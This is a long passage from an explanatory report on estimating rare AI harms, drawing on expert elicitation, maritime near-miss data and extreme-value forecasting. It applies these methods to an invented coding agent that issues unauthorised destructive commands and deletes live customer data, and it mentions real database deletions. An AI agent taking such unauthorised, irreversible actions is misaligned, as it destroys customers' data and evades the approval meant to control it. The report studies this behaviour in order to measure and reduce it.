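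Suppose a third invented expert, C, answers 20 seed questions, ten about how often things fail and ten about how severe the consequences are. C's answers fall 1, 4, 4, 1 on frequency, like A's, and 4, 1, 2, 3 on severity, like B's. Scored separately, C gets 0.83 for frequency and 0.0001 for severity. If all 20 answers are scored together, the counts are 5, 5, 6 and 4, and the calibration score is 0.0009. With that combined score, C would probably fall below the cutoff, and the company would lose an excellent judge of failure frequency.

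The classical model has a partial remedy, called item weights. The analyst keeps one calibration score per expert but uses a separate information score for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question counts for less on that question. Item weights did at least as well as fixed weights in 27 of the 33 studies, when tested on the same seed questions used to set the weights. But they work only if experts give wider ranges on questions they know less about. If C's severity ranges were as narrow as B's, item weights would give C more influence on severity.

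Weights that depend on the subject need a separate set of seed questions for each subject. Splitting the usual ten questions into two groups of five would leave too few in each group to expose overconfidence reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time has about a 5% chance of missing no more than two questions out of ten, but about a 19% chance of missing no more than one out of five.

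Experts' performance may vary between sets of questions. When researchers divided some older studies with more than 22 seed questions into parts, the same experts sometimes did much better on one part than on another. The division wasn't random, so the parts may have covered different subjects, but chance could also explain much of the variation.

About ten questions per subject therefore looks like a practical minimum, and even with ten, luck still affects the results a lot. A company that can't find that many would do better to ask people only about the subjects they work on, and to weight their answers equally within each subject. For example, database administrators could estimate the chance of permanent loss, and the staff who handle customers' claims could estimate its cost.

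### Experts who share the same errors

Test scores don't show whether experts make the same mistakes. Ten database administrators who trained together and read about the same three deleted databases are not ten independent sources of information.

Merrick and van Dorp deal with this problem in *Speaking the Truth in Maritime Risk Assessment*, in a model of the comparisons that experts made for the Washington State Ferries. An earlier version of the analysis had assumed that the experts' answers did not draw on overlapping information. The newer model instead uses a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each expert's errors vary and how closely they move with everyone else's. The variance of the estimated risk factors, the β values, is then proportional to

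1 / (1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ 1)

where the bold-looking 1 on each side of Σ⁻¹ stands for a list of ones, one per expert. The formula becomes simpler if all n experts have equally large errors and every pair of experts has the same correlation, ρ. The panel then supplies as much information as this number of independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and 100 are worth slightly less than two. Four experts from different backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.1, are worth about three independent ones.

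Correlation between experts' errors can make the company's ranges much wider. Suppose ten administrators judge on average that production access makes permanent loss 20 times as likely, and each one's answer is typically off by a factor of three. The 95% range for the ratio is about 10 to 40 if their errors are independent, but about 4 to 99 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

The analyst can only partly estimate the correlation between the experts' errors from their answers. An error in this model is a departure from the fitted formula, so correlation shows up when several experts depart from the formula together. If all ten administrators exaggerate the danger of production access by the same factor every time, the exaggeration becomes part of the estimate of β and no error appears. The analyst can add a prior belief about how correlated the experts are, which widens the range but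 doesn't correct the bias.

Seed questions can reveal a shared bias, because their correct answers come from outside the panel. If nine of the ten administrators overestimate the same measured ratio, the company should suspect that they also overestimate similar ratios it can't measure.

The classical model is less prone to false precision from shared errors because it averages the experts' distributions, and the average of two identical distributions is the same distribution. Adding a second expert who thinks exactly like the first therefore doesn't narrow the combined range, though it does double that view's weight relative to the others.

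### Forecasters and simulated experts

Most of the evidence for performance weighting comes from fields such as public health, ecology and volcanology. For AI, Touzet and colleagues list "scalable, calibrated expert judgment" among the methods that still need technical development.

One option is to recruit people who have already forecast well. In a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, the winning team picked its superforecasters by their results and in effect gave no weight to 98% of its participants. The tournament's questions were about current events, however. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop thought some superforecasters could match specialists on certain estimates, but doubted they could do so on highly technical questions about AI. They leave open whether superforecasters can judge how much a model's abilities would help with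 one step of a cyberattack.

A superforecaster is probably more useful for estimating how quickly customers will adopt a new agent than for judging whether a particular backup would survive a deletion. The company can test this by giving forecasters and engineers the same seed questions.

Language models can also play the experts. The SaferAI team used a language model to generate detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists, such as an operator who tests companies' defences by attacking them. It then had a model answer as each of five specialists and averaged the results. The estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This is only modest support for the method, because matching one group doesn't show which group was right.

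The team also compared the model's estimates based on two different tests of similar abilities, and the estimates agreed to within 3.6 percentage points. A model that was always too pessimistic could be just as consistent, so this agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

Five profiles played by one model are also unlikely to make independent errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, an invented figure, the five would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Using models from several companies might help, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

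Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity. The model making the estimate is built in much the same way as the system it is assessing, so it may have the same blind spots. They also cite research in which different language models gave inconsistent answers and favoured well-documented contexts. The private details of a customer's backups are very poorly documented.

Language models have a large advantage because they can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon, which would remove most of the luck in a ten-question test. The answers must not be in the model's training data, or the test will measure memory instead of judgment. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model that makes the estimates.

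### Finding seed questions for an AI system

Good seed questions closely resemble the target questions. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people do and the results don't predict how well experts perform in their own field. They recommend using unpublished data, forthcoming reports and unusual subsets of existing data, and an AI operator has plenty of all three in its logs.

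| Invented seed question | Source of the answer | When the question goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Of the next 200 test restores, how many will fail? | Recovery drills | When customers change how they back up |
| For what share of deleted tables does someone notice within an hour? | Incident records | When monitoring changes |
| How many unauthorised destructive commands will the new model issue in 100,000 replayed tasks? | Replay | At the next model release |
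| How many times as common are such commands without human approval? | Runs in both situations | At the next model release |

Questions about the model's behaviour go out of date quickly. Someone who judged last year's agent well may have learned how that agent behaved, and a new model may behave differently. But each release also supplies new questions. OpenAI's replay study measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour before and after a release, and experts could have made a forecast for each one in advance.

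But the chi-square calculation assumes that the 20 questions are independent tests, and questions about a single release are not. If the new model turns out to be much more careful than anyone expected, most of the answers could fall below everyone's ranges, and otherwise good experts would score as badly as B. Spreading the questions over several releases and several parts of the system reduces this problem.

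The target events are also rarer than any the company can use to test its experts. It may have hundreds of failed restores to ask about but only two permanent losses. An expert who is well calibrated on events that happen 20% of the time may still be badly wrong about events that happen once in 1,000 attempts, and the company can't detect this with seed questions about common events.

Whether the company questions experts in person or remotely may also matter. Nearly all of the 33 studies questioned them in person. Colson and Cooke note that experts did worse in a set of World Health Organization panels that worked remotely, though the remote format may not have been the cause. SaferAI's experts worked separately over a longer period because it is hard to get specialists together.

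The company should therefore test experts mostly on backups, monitoring and recovery. These subjects change slowly enough for a test score to remain useful, and they largely determine whether a destructive command causes permanent loss. For a new model's behaviour, the time needed to write and score 20 seed questions would usually be better spent on a larger replay.

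## Using near misses

The invented coding agent issued about 1,000 unauthorised destructive commands in 10 million tasks, and two of them destroyed data permanently. The rest were near misses, meaning triggering incidents that did not end in harm. A fall to 800 commands next year would probably not be due to chance, whereas the company could learn almost nothing from a fall from two losses to one. It can therefore use near misses to answer questions that harm events are too rare to settle, as long as near misses rise and fall with the harm.

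The Prince William Sound team had no near-miss data. The National Research Council called this "a potentially more serious omission" than the poor response to the team's questionnaires, though most maritime safety studies had the same gap. The nuclear industry collects near misses, which it calls precursors, to find what could cause an accident before one happens.

### Finding close encounters in tracking data

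Ship tracking later filled much of the gap. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. International rules have required it since 2004, and *A Big Data Analytics Method for the Evaluation of Ship-Ship Collision Risk* (Zhang, Montewka and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 400,000 ships carry one. Analysts can search the recorded tracks for moments when two ships came too close.

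Counting near misses requires a rule for what "too close" means. One rule uses both ships' present course and speed to calculate how close they will pass and how soon. Two ships due to pass 200 metres apart are more worrying if they will do so in four minutes than in 40. Another rule draws a zone around each ship that a navigator wants to keep clear, known as a ship domain, and counts every time another vessel enters it. In many versions, the zone grows with the ship's length and speed.

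*Improving Near Miss Detection* (Du et al.) distinguishes definitions of a near miss based on nearness to an accident from those based on evasive action. Zhang and colleagues took the second approach, searching 13 months of passenger ferry tracks in the Gulf of Finland for manoeuvres that crews made to avoid another ship.

Rules based on distance tend to count a lot of ordinary traffic as near misses. *Detection of hazardous encounters at the North Sea from AIS data* describes tests that the Dutch research institute MARIN ran on a month of data from a busy junction. Most of the relevant cases ranked high, but many normal encounters ranked just as high.

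### Converting encounters into collisions

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for ship-ship collision*, trace the usual formula to two papers from the early 1970s:

expected collisions = collision candidates × causation probability

A collision candidate is an encounter that could end in a collision if nobody reacted. The causation probability is the chance that the crews fail to prevent the collision, through human error or mechanical failure. This probability combines the chance that something goes wrong and the chance that an accident follows, which the Prince William Sound team treated separately.

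Finnish researchers estimated causation probabilities for the waters between Helsinki and Tallinn, where ferries cross the main east-west shipping route. They used a geometric model to count the ships that would have been on a collision course if no crew had reacted to other ships. They also counted near-collisions, in which one ship entered an ellipse around another, in seven months of AIS data. Accident records showed two summer collisions in about 20 years, or 0.1 a year.

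| Type of encounter | Collision candidates a year (model) | Near-collisions a year (AIS) | Causation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 5,538 | 95 | 1 in 96,000 |
| Overtaking | 382 | 54.5 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Head-on | 58 | 14 | 1 in 6,800 |

The researchers' formula gives every near-collision the same chance of becoming a collision, about 1 in 1,600, so the differences in the last column come entirely from how often candidates turned into near-collisions. The collisions provide no evidence for the estimate that a head-on candidate is 14 times as dangerous as a crossing one, because the accident records didn't give the type of encounter.

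The overtaking figure also depends partly on an assumption. The original ellipse gave 252 overtaking near-collisions a year, because ships in traffic lanes routinely overtake at close range. The researchers narrowed the ellipse until the count matched the average of the other two types. Without that adjustment, the estimated chance of a collision per near-collision would be about 1 in 3,600.

Even with a perfect count of encounters, the estimate would be very uncertain. The Poisson limits for two collisions are 0.24 and 7.22, so the estimate of 1 in 1,600 could be anywhere from about 1 in 450 to 1 in 14,000. Near misses can show which waters or seasons have more dangerous encounters, but converting them into collisions with this formula still depends on the accident record. *Quantitative Ship Collision Frequency Estimation Models* reports that most models used to calculate causation probabilities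 ignore uncertainty.

### Testing whether encounters predict collisions

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich proposed that every 300 unsafe acts come with 29 minor injuries and one major injury or death. Much near-miss analysis rests on a similar assumption that minor and serious events share causes and occur in a fairly steady ratio. Rawson and Brito, in *A Critique of the Use of Domain Analysis for Spatial Collision Risk*, point out that few maritime studies have tested this assumption.

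They did so for the continental United States. Using AIS data for June 2018, they compared the positions of about 2,800 vessels every minute and found 348,543 encounters. They then divided the map into hexagons of about 2,600 square kilometres and compared the encounters in each with 2,524 collisions recorded between 2002 and mid-2015. They also tested a much simpler predictor, the number of hours vessels spent in each hexagon.

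| Vessel type | Correlation of collisions with encounters | Correlation of collisions with hours of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Passenger | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Recreational | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Fishing | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| All vessels | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Encounters were a much better predictor than traffic for commercial ships, but no better for passenger vessels, recreational vessels, or all vessels together. An AI operator should likewise check whether near misses predict harm better than the number of tasks does. If they don't, they add no useful information to the usage logs.

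Fishing boats often work in groups, so they come close to one another without necessarily risking a collision. They are also less likely to carry AIS, and their crews may report fewer collisions. For all vessels, the correlation ranged from 0.36 with the smallest hexagons to 0.63 with the largest. More than ten nautical miles from the coast, the correlation fell to 0.06, perhaps because AIS reception is worse there and collisions are few. The encounters and collisions also came from different years, which may have weakened the correlations.

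A correlation across places doesn't show how collisions would change if something altered the traffic. Rawson and Brito tried to predict such a change for a hypothetical wind farm in the Strait of Juan de Fuca, between Washington State and Vancouver Island. They rerouted a month of recorded ship tracks around it, and the number of encounters rose from 9 to 79. With a causation probability of about 1 in 20,000, taken from an earlier study, the expected collision rate rose from one in 189 years to one in 21.5. But the rerouting ignored other ships, which real crews would often have turned to avoid. Rawson and Brito say that the method needs a correction for this and that nobody knows how large it should be.

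The problem also affects real decisions. Two consultancies used ship domains to assess the same proposed offshore wind farm in Britain. One predicted that collisions would rise from about one every six years to one every four, an increase of 50%. The other predicted a rise from one every 47 years to one every 46, or 2.2%.

### When near misses are good evidence

A near miss is good evidence about a harm if it lies on the same causal path. Two cargo ships that pass unexpectedly close might have collided if one had turned later, but two trawlers working side by side were probably not in that danger. Similarly, when a reviewer stops a coding agent from deleting a live database, the reviewer was the only safeguard against possible harm. An agent that deletes its own temporary files would not have caused that harm, even if a monitor flags the deletion.

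Detection also has to be consistent. Encounters seem to disappear where AIS reception fades, and the better-managed tanker companies in Alaska reported more failures because they recorded more of them. If the coding company improves its monitor in July, the number of near misses it detects will rise even if the agent behaves as before. Running both versions of the monitor on the same month of logs would show how much of the rise comes from the monitor.

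The chance that a near miss turns into harm must be stable too, or at least known for each situation. Zhang and colleagues scored the collision risk when ferry crews began to turn away, and the scores tended to be lower in bad weather. Crews may keep a greater distance in a storm, but a given distance may also be less safe then. An analyst who applied one causation probability to all encounters would miss any such change in risk. Similarly, if the coding agent's customers stop testing their backups, each destructive command will become more dangerous even though the number of commands stays the same.

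### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Road safety researchers can estimate crash rates from near misses without assuming a fixed ratio between the two. They measure how severe each near miss was, then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to estimate how often events severe enough to be crashes would occur. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes a 2006 study by Songchitruksa and Tarko that used this method to estimate how often crashes occur at urban intersections, without using any crash records.

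A common measure of severity is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. If a junction has many encounters at 1.5 seconds, fewer at one second and very few at half a second, an analyst can fit a curve to these counts and extend it to zero, the value for a crash.

One version, called peaks over threshold, keeps only the encounters that are more severe than some threshold and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The probability that such an encounter goes beyond the threshold by more than y is

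(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how quickly encounters become rarer as they get more severe. The shape ξ determines whether that decline slows (positive ξ) or speeds up until it reaches a maximum possible severity (negative ξ). When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes the main alternative, block maxima, which splits the record into equal periods and keeps the most severe event in each.

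Suppose an invented junction has 2,400 encounters a year with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.15 seconds. Reaching zero means going 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold, so y is 1.5. With ξ at zero, the probability is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the junction should have a crash about every nine years. Small changes in ξ make an enormous difference:

| Shape ξ (invented junction) | Expected time between crashes |
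|---|---|
| −0.05 | About 440 years |
| 0 | About 9 years |
| 0.05 | About 17 months |

The table holds σ fixed. In a real fit, changes in ξ and σ would partly offset each other, so the range would be narrower. Still, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of encounters beyond the threshold. A month of video with 200 such encounters gives a standard error of 0.07, larger than the gap between neighbouring rows.

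The method also assumes that severity changes smoothly all the way to a crash. That may be wrong if most near misses involve drivers who brake late and most crashes involve drivers who never look up from their phones. Data on late braking, however much we had, would then not help us estimate how many drivers are looking at their phones. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites studies in which extreme-value methods predicted crash frequency better than regression models, so the assumption seems useful on at least some roads.

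### Forecasting a language model's rare failures

Jones and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. They measure severity by a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A model may answer a query safely when tested once but still give a dangerous answer one time in 10,000. A test without any failures can therefore contain near misses of different severity.

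Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the worst queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically produces the behaviour once in a million replies, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. The value of −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 100,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 60 replies.

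To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of only the highest, was too low in 72%.

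The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been off by much more. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because the researchers could compute this directly from the model without sampling thousands of replies. In a smaller test with sampled replies, they correctly predicted three-quarters of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

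The method did less well at helping testers decide which of two models to use to search for harmful queries. It picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the choice made more than a 100-fold difference.

Two limits matter most for a deployed system. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but a popular chatbot can receive billions. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source. A line fitted to last month's queries may no longer apply once users give an agent new kinds of work or attackers adapt to its defences.

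Later work has made the elicitation probabilities easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports on 313 harmful requests to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 10,000 sampled replies per request included at least one harmful reply for 74% of them. To avoid so much sampling, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the alteration. A reply that the alteration made 100 times as likely counts as one-hundredth of a reply.

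The same researchers found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording is a poor guide to behaviour in real use. They were able to predict average and worst-case harm on new queries with extreme-value theory. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts push a model past a severe level of resource consumption, and tests the method on 12 models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure doesn't show how likely it is. A tester who finds a prompt that makes the coding agent wipe a database still doesn't know how often customers will write anything like it.

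*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily a fitted tail can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the shape parameter ξ of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009, even though the pilot had passed a standard test of fit. The scores also ran from 0 to 1 and piled up near 1, which made the tails look very heavy until Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale.

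Zhou recommends setting a minimum sample size in advance and checking that ξ stays about the same when the threshold moves slightly. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models takes about 1,570 results beyond the threshold per model, and a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,280. A coding agent with 1,000 triggering incidents in total has far too few for either comparison.

Another difference is that the road method predicts crashes, while the language-model method predicts bad outputs, which correspond to triggering incidents. The coding company could use Jones and colleagues' method to forecast how often a new agent will issue destructive commands, but not how often those commands will destroy data. Data loss is hard to predict by extrapolation because recovery often has no smooth scale of severity. A customer may lose nothing or everything depending on whether it has a good backup.

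### Near misses a coding agent can produce

The company has several possible sources of near misses, and each can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to risk.

| Signal | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | A reviewer refuses a command to delete a table | Stricter reviewers block more harmless commands |
| Reversed action | An engineer restores a deleted table from backup | Better backups turn losses into near misses |
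| User correction | A customer tells the agent to stop deleting files | Most corrections concern style or preference, and inattentive users make few |
| Monitor alert | Software flags an unauthorised deletion | A new monitor or alert threshold changes the count |

Reversed actions are probably the best evidence about permanent loss, because the data had been deleted and only recovery prevented the harm. The deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were reversed because the hosting companies still had copies. Reversed actions are also the rarest of the four kinds of near miss. Blocked actions are more common and show what the agent tried to do, but not whether a backup would have worked.

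User corrections are the weakest evidence, and the company should count only those where the agent had issued or was about to issue an unauthorised destructive command. Monitor alerts work well for comparing two models if the same monitor checks both on the same tasks, as in OpenAI's replay of coding work with Astra and Sol.

One mistake can produce several signals. An agent might try to delete a table, get blocked, and try eight more times with slightly different commands. Rawson and Brito had a similar problem with ships that stayed close together for several minutes, so they merged detections of the same pair less than ten minutes apart and kept only the closest approach. The company could merge attempts on the same data within one task and keep only the one that got furthest.

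### Weighting near misses by situation

Even a clean, consistent count can mislead if it treats every near miss as equal. The company's database administrators judged that a destructive command is 20 times as likely to cause permanent loss with production access and 5 times as likely without human approval. Two invented safeguards show the effect:

| Safeguard (all figures invented) | Triggering incidents prevented | Fall in near misses | Fall in expected harm |
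|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents half the incidents in sandboxes with approval | 300 of 600 | 30% | 6% |
| Prevents all the incidents in production without approval | 10 of 10 | 1% | 20% |

The last column is the number of incidents in each situation multiplied by their relative chance of loss. It totals 4,900 across the four situations. The first safeguard removes 300 incidents with a relative chance of loss of 1, and the second removes 10 with a relative chance of 100. A manager who judged the safeguards by how many near misses they remove would choose the first, although the second prevents more than three times as much harm.

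Raw totals can move in the opposite direction to expected harm. Suppose that next year the incidents in sandboxes with approval fall from 600 to 380, those in production without approval rise from 10 to 30, and nothing else changes. Near misses fall by 20%, from 1,000 to 800, but expected harm rises by 36%, because the weighted total goes from 4,900 to 6,680. This could easily happen if customers come to trust the agent more and let it work unsupervised on live systems.

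Weighting makes the yearly total less precise because a few heavily weighted incidents dominate it. With these figures, the 1,000 incidents provide only as much information as about 170 equally weighted ones. The total then varies by chance by about 15% either way, compared with 6% for the raw count. This is still far narrower than the 30-fold range from two losses.

The weights are a larger source of error because they come from expert judgment. If removing approval doubles the risk in a sandbox but multiplies it by 15 in production, the first safeguard cuts expected harm by 5% and the second by 50%. The second safeguard is better under either set of weights, but these weights more than double its estimated benefit. The company should publish the counts for each situation alongside the weighted total so that it can recalculate earlier years whenever it revises the weights.

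## Combining the parts into a harm rate with its uncertainty

If the invented company multiplied its incident counts by its best guesses of the risk in each situation, it would get a single harm rate with no range. The National Research Council found the same fault in the Alaskan study. To get a range, the company has to carry the uncertainty in every part through to the total, as Merrick and van Dorp do for ferries in *Speaking the Truth in Maritime Risk Assessment*.

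### Sampling from distributions

They replaced the numbers in the maritime formula with probability distributions. Each starts as a prior, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and the data turn it into a posterior. The priors were vague, so the posteriors depended almost entirely on the data and the experts' answers.

For rates, such as engine failures per year or the yearly frequency of a situation, they used gamma distributions, which allow only positive values. With a vague prior, the typical error in the rate is about 10% after 100 events and about 50% after four. For the experts' ratios, they used a posterior for the β values that widens when the experts disagree or share errors.

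Nobody had logged human errors on the ferries, but records of past accidents listed 51 triggering incidents over ten years. Of these, 35 were human errors and 16 were mechanical failures, so the human share was 69%, with a 90% interval of about 58% to 79%. In Alaska, the team had estimated human errors by multiplying mechanical failures by four, following a rule of thumb that people cause 80% of incidents. The ferry records give a multiplier between about 1.4 and 3.7, so the rule of thumb would probably have overstated human error on the ferries.

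No neat formula gives the distribution of the final total, so a computer builds it up by repeated sampling:

1. Draw a failure rate for each type of ferry and a value for the human share of incidents.
2. Draw a set of β values, which determine how risky the situations are relative to one another.
3. Draw a yearly frequency for each situation, put all the values into the formula and add up the expected collisions.
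4. Record the total and start again.

The 90% interval is the range covered by the middle 90% of the recorded totals. For San Francisco Bay, 1,000 rounds took about four and a half hours, or roughly half an hour on ten processors. The calculation for a coding agent with eight situations would take a few seconds on a laptop.

### Ferry plans for San Francisco Bay

California was considering adding up to 100 ferries to the 14 already running on San Francisco Bay. *Assessing Uncertainty in Simulation Based Maritime Risk Assessment* (Merrick, van Dorp and Dinesh, 2005) estimated how often ferries would come close enough to other vessels for a collision to be possible. The simulation had 5,277 streams of traffic, each with its own uncertain arrival rate. For example, container ships bound for Oakland's outer harbour made 176 recorded trips, on average 4.44 days apart, which is enough data to estimate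 their arrival rate to within about 15%. The simulation drew a new set of rates for every simulated year.

The existing service produced about 640,000 of these situations a year, with a 90% interval of less than 0.1% either way. The smallest expansion produced about 980,000 and the two larger ones 7.2 million and 12.6 million, so the ranking by this measure was clear.

The interval is probably too narrow, because it shrinks with every extra simulated year even though simulating more years adds no information about real traffic. But the plans differ so much that a wider interval would almost certainly not change their ranking.

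The ranking became less clear when Merrick and van Dorp turned situations into expected collisions. The 90% interval was 0.45 to 3.44 collisions a year for the existing service and 0.54 to 3.99 for the smallest expansion. The two larger plans were still almost certainly worse. The smallest expansion had about 50% more situations, but each was less dangerous on average, because under its timetable two other vessels were less often near a ferry at once.

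The study had no budget to question experts in San Francisco, so the team used the judgments of experts on the Washington State Ferries instead. The team called this part of the analysis "illustrative, not definitive".

The collision intervals also seem to leave out a large source of uncertainty, the baseline probability p0, which sets the absolute level of risk. The published steps don't include sampling p0, so the analysis appears to treat it as known. Each 90% collision interval spans a factor of about 7.5, whereas a rate estimated from two recorded accidents would have a 90% interval spanning a factor of 18, even if nothing else were uncertain.

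### Comparing options with the same sampled values

Merrick and van Dorp concluded from the overlapping intervals that the comparison between the existing service and the smallest expansion was inconclusive. They may be right, but overlap alone doesn't establish it. Suppose one plan has 100 dangerous situations a year and another has 118, and the chance that a situation leads to a collision is the same under both plans but could be anything from 1% to 8%. The first plan then has between 1 and 8 expected collisions a year and the second between 1.2 and 9.4. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet the second plan has 18% more expected collisions whatever the true chance is.

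The remedy is to draw one set of values, calculate the result for both options with those same values, record the difference, and repeat. Errors that affect both options equally then cancel out. In San Francisco, some uncertainty would have remained because the smallest expansion changed the kinds of situation as well as their number, and its advantage depended on how much danger a second nearby vessel adds.

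Merrick and van Dorp did use this method for the Washington State Ferries. They compared four safety measures, each with an assumed effect:

| Safety measure | Assumed effect |
|---|---|
| International safety management rules for the whole fleet | 30% fewer human errors, 3.7% fewer mechanical failures |
| The same rules for high-speed ferries only | The same reductions, on those ferries |
| Better maintenance and backup equipment | 50% fewer mechanical failures |
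| Wider separation for high-speed ferries | 50% fewer encounters within one mile |

The first three results had little uncertainty because they depended only on the share of triggering incidents caused by people rather than machines. For instance, if people cause 58% to 79% of these incidents, a 30% cut in human errors removes 17% to 24% of the incidents aboard the ferries. The result for wider separation was less certain because it also depended on the simulation and on the experts' view of how much distance matters. Fleet-wide safety management still did clearly better than applying the same rules to high-speed ferries alone, as it had in the original study.

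These narrow ranges depend on the assumed effects being right. The analysis treated the 30% as exact, although it was an estimate. If the rules had prevented only 10% of human errors, sampling everything else carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

### Anchoring the coding agent's rate

The company's weighted total of incidents is still only a relative measure of risk:

600 × 1 + 300 × 5 + 90 × 20 + 10 × 100 = 4,900

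Anchoring turns it into a rate by estimating p0, here the chance that an incident in the safest situation ends in permanent loss. The expected number of losses is 4,900 × p0. Two customers lost data during the year, so the best estimate of p0 is 2/4,900, or about 0.0004.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Incidents | Chance of loss per incident | Expected losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, with human approval | 600 | 0.04% | 0.24 |
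| Sandbox, without approval | 300 | 0.2% | 0.61 |
| Production, with human approval | 90 | 0.8% | 0.73 |
| Production, without approval | 10 | 4.1% | 0.41 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2.0 |

To put a range on the total, the company can use the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an analyst with no other information. For a Poisson rate, this prior in effect adds half an event to the count. The posterior for the yearly rate is a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a 90% interval of 0.57 to 5.5.

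This is a tenfold range, compared with 30-fold for the limits of 0.24 and 7.22. It is narrower because it is a 90% interval instead of a 95% interval and because it uses a prior. Anchoring forces the total from the model of situations to match the count, so the model doesn't make the company's estimate of the total for last year's mix of tasks any more precise.

Uncertainty in the rate changes what the company should prepare for. If the company treated 2.5 losses a year as the exact rate, it would put the chance of six or more losses next year at 4%. Allowing for the uncertainty raises this to 10%.

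The model becomes useful when the agent or its use changes. In the previous section's example, customers let the agent work unsupervised on more live systems, and the weighted total rose from 4,900 to 6,680. The expected rate rises in proportion, to 3.4 losses a year, with an interval of 0.78 to 7.5. If replay instead shows that a new version of the agent issues half as many destructive commands in every situation, the company can forecast 1.25 losses a year, with an interval of 0.29 to 2.8, before the new version has caused any. This forecast assumes that the new version's destructive commands are no more dangerous than the old one's, which would be false if the new version made fewer mistakes but also deleted the backups.

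Starting from a more common event would give a narrower range. Suppose the company finds that the agent deleted live customer data 40 times in the year, and that 10 of 200 recovery drills failed. Multiplying 40 by 5% again gives two expected losses, but now the 95% range is about 1 to 4. This estimate is better only if the drills resemble actual emergencies. If engineers know when a drill is coming and choose an easy database, the failure rate in real emergencies will be higher than in the drills.

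### Requiring approval on production systems

Suppose the company requires human approval for every production task. The ten incidents in production without approval would then each have a relative weight of 20 instead of 100, and the weighted total would fall by 16%, from 4,900 to 4,100. Since p0 multiplies both totals, the loss rate would also fall by 16%, whether the true rate is 0.57 or 5.5 losses a year. The number of losses prevented is much less certain, ranging from 0.09 to 0.9 a year.

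The percentage does depend on the experts' ratios and on the incident counts:

| Change to the invented figures | Cut in expected losses |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Removing approval doubles the risk, instead of multiplying it by 5 | 6% |
| Removing approval multiplies the risk by 10 | 24% |
| Production access multiplies the risk by 10, instead of 20 | 11% |
| Production access multiplies the risk by 40 | 21% |
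| 5 incidents in production without approval, instead of 10 | 9% |
| 18 incidents in production without approval | 25% |
| Removing approval doubles the risk in a sandbox but multiplies it by 15 in production | 47% |

The count of ten incidents matters about as much as the experts' judgment of approval, and it is easier to improve because the company can replay more tasks from that situation. The last row has the largest effect, so the separate questions about approval in sandboxes and in production are worth the experts' extra time.

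The production rule is the better choice unless the company can hire enough reviewers. Requiring approval for sandbox tasks would cut the weighted total by 24%, more than the production rule would, if reviewers stopped 80% of harmful commands, as an approval ratio of 5 implies. But it would give them 3 million more tasks, compared with 100,000 for the production rule. If the extra work meant that they stopped only 70%, the weighted total would be 5,050, slightly more than with no new safeguard.

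### SaferAI's cyber-misuse models

SaferAI has made the fullest attempt to do something similar for AI, in its work on criminals and governments using AI for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies them.

| Step | In the cyber models |
|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Nine combinations of attacker, target and type of attack |
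| Split each scenario into factors | Number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success, damage per successful attack |
| Estimate the baseline | Past cases and threat reports, assuming that attackers get no real help from AI |
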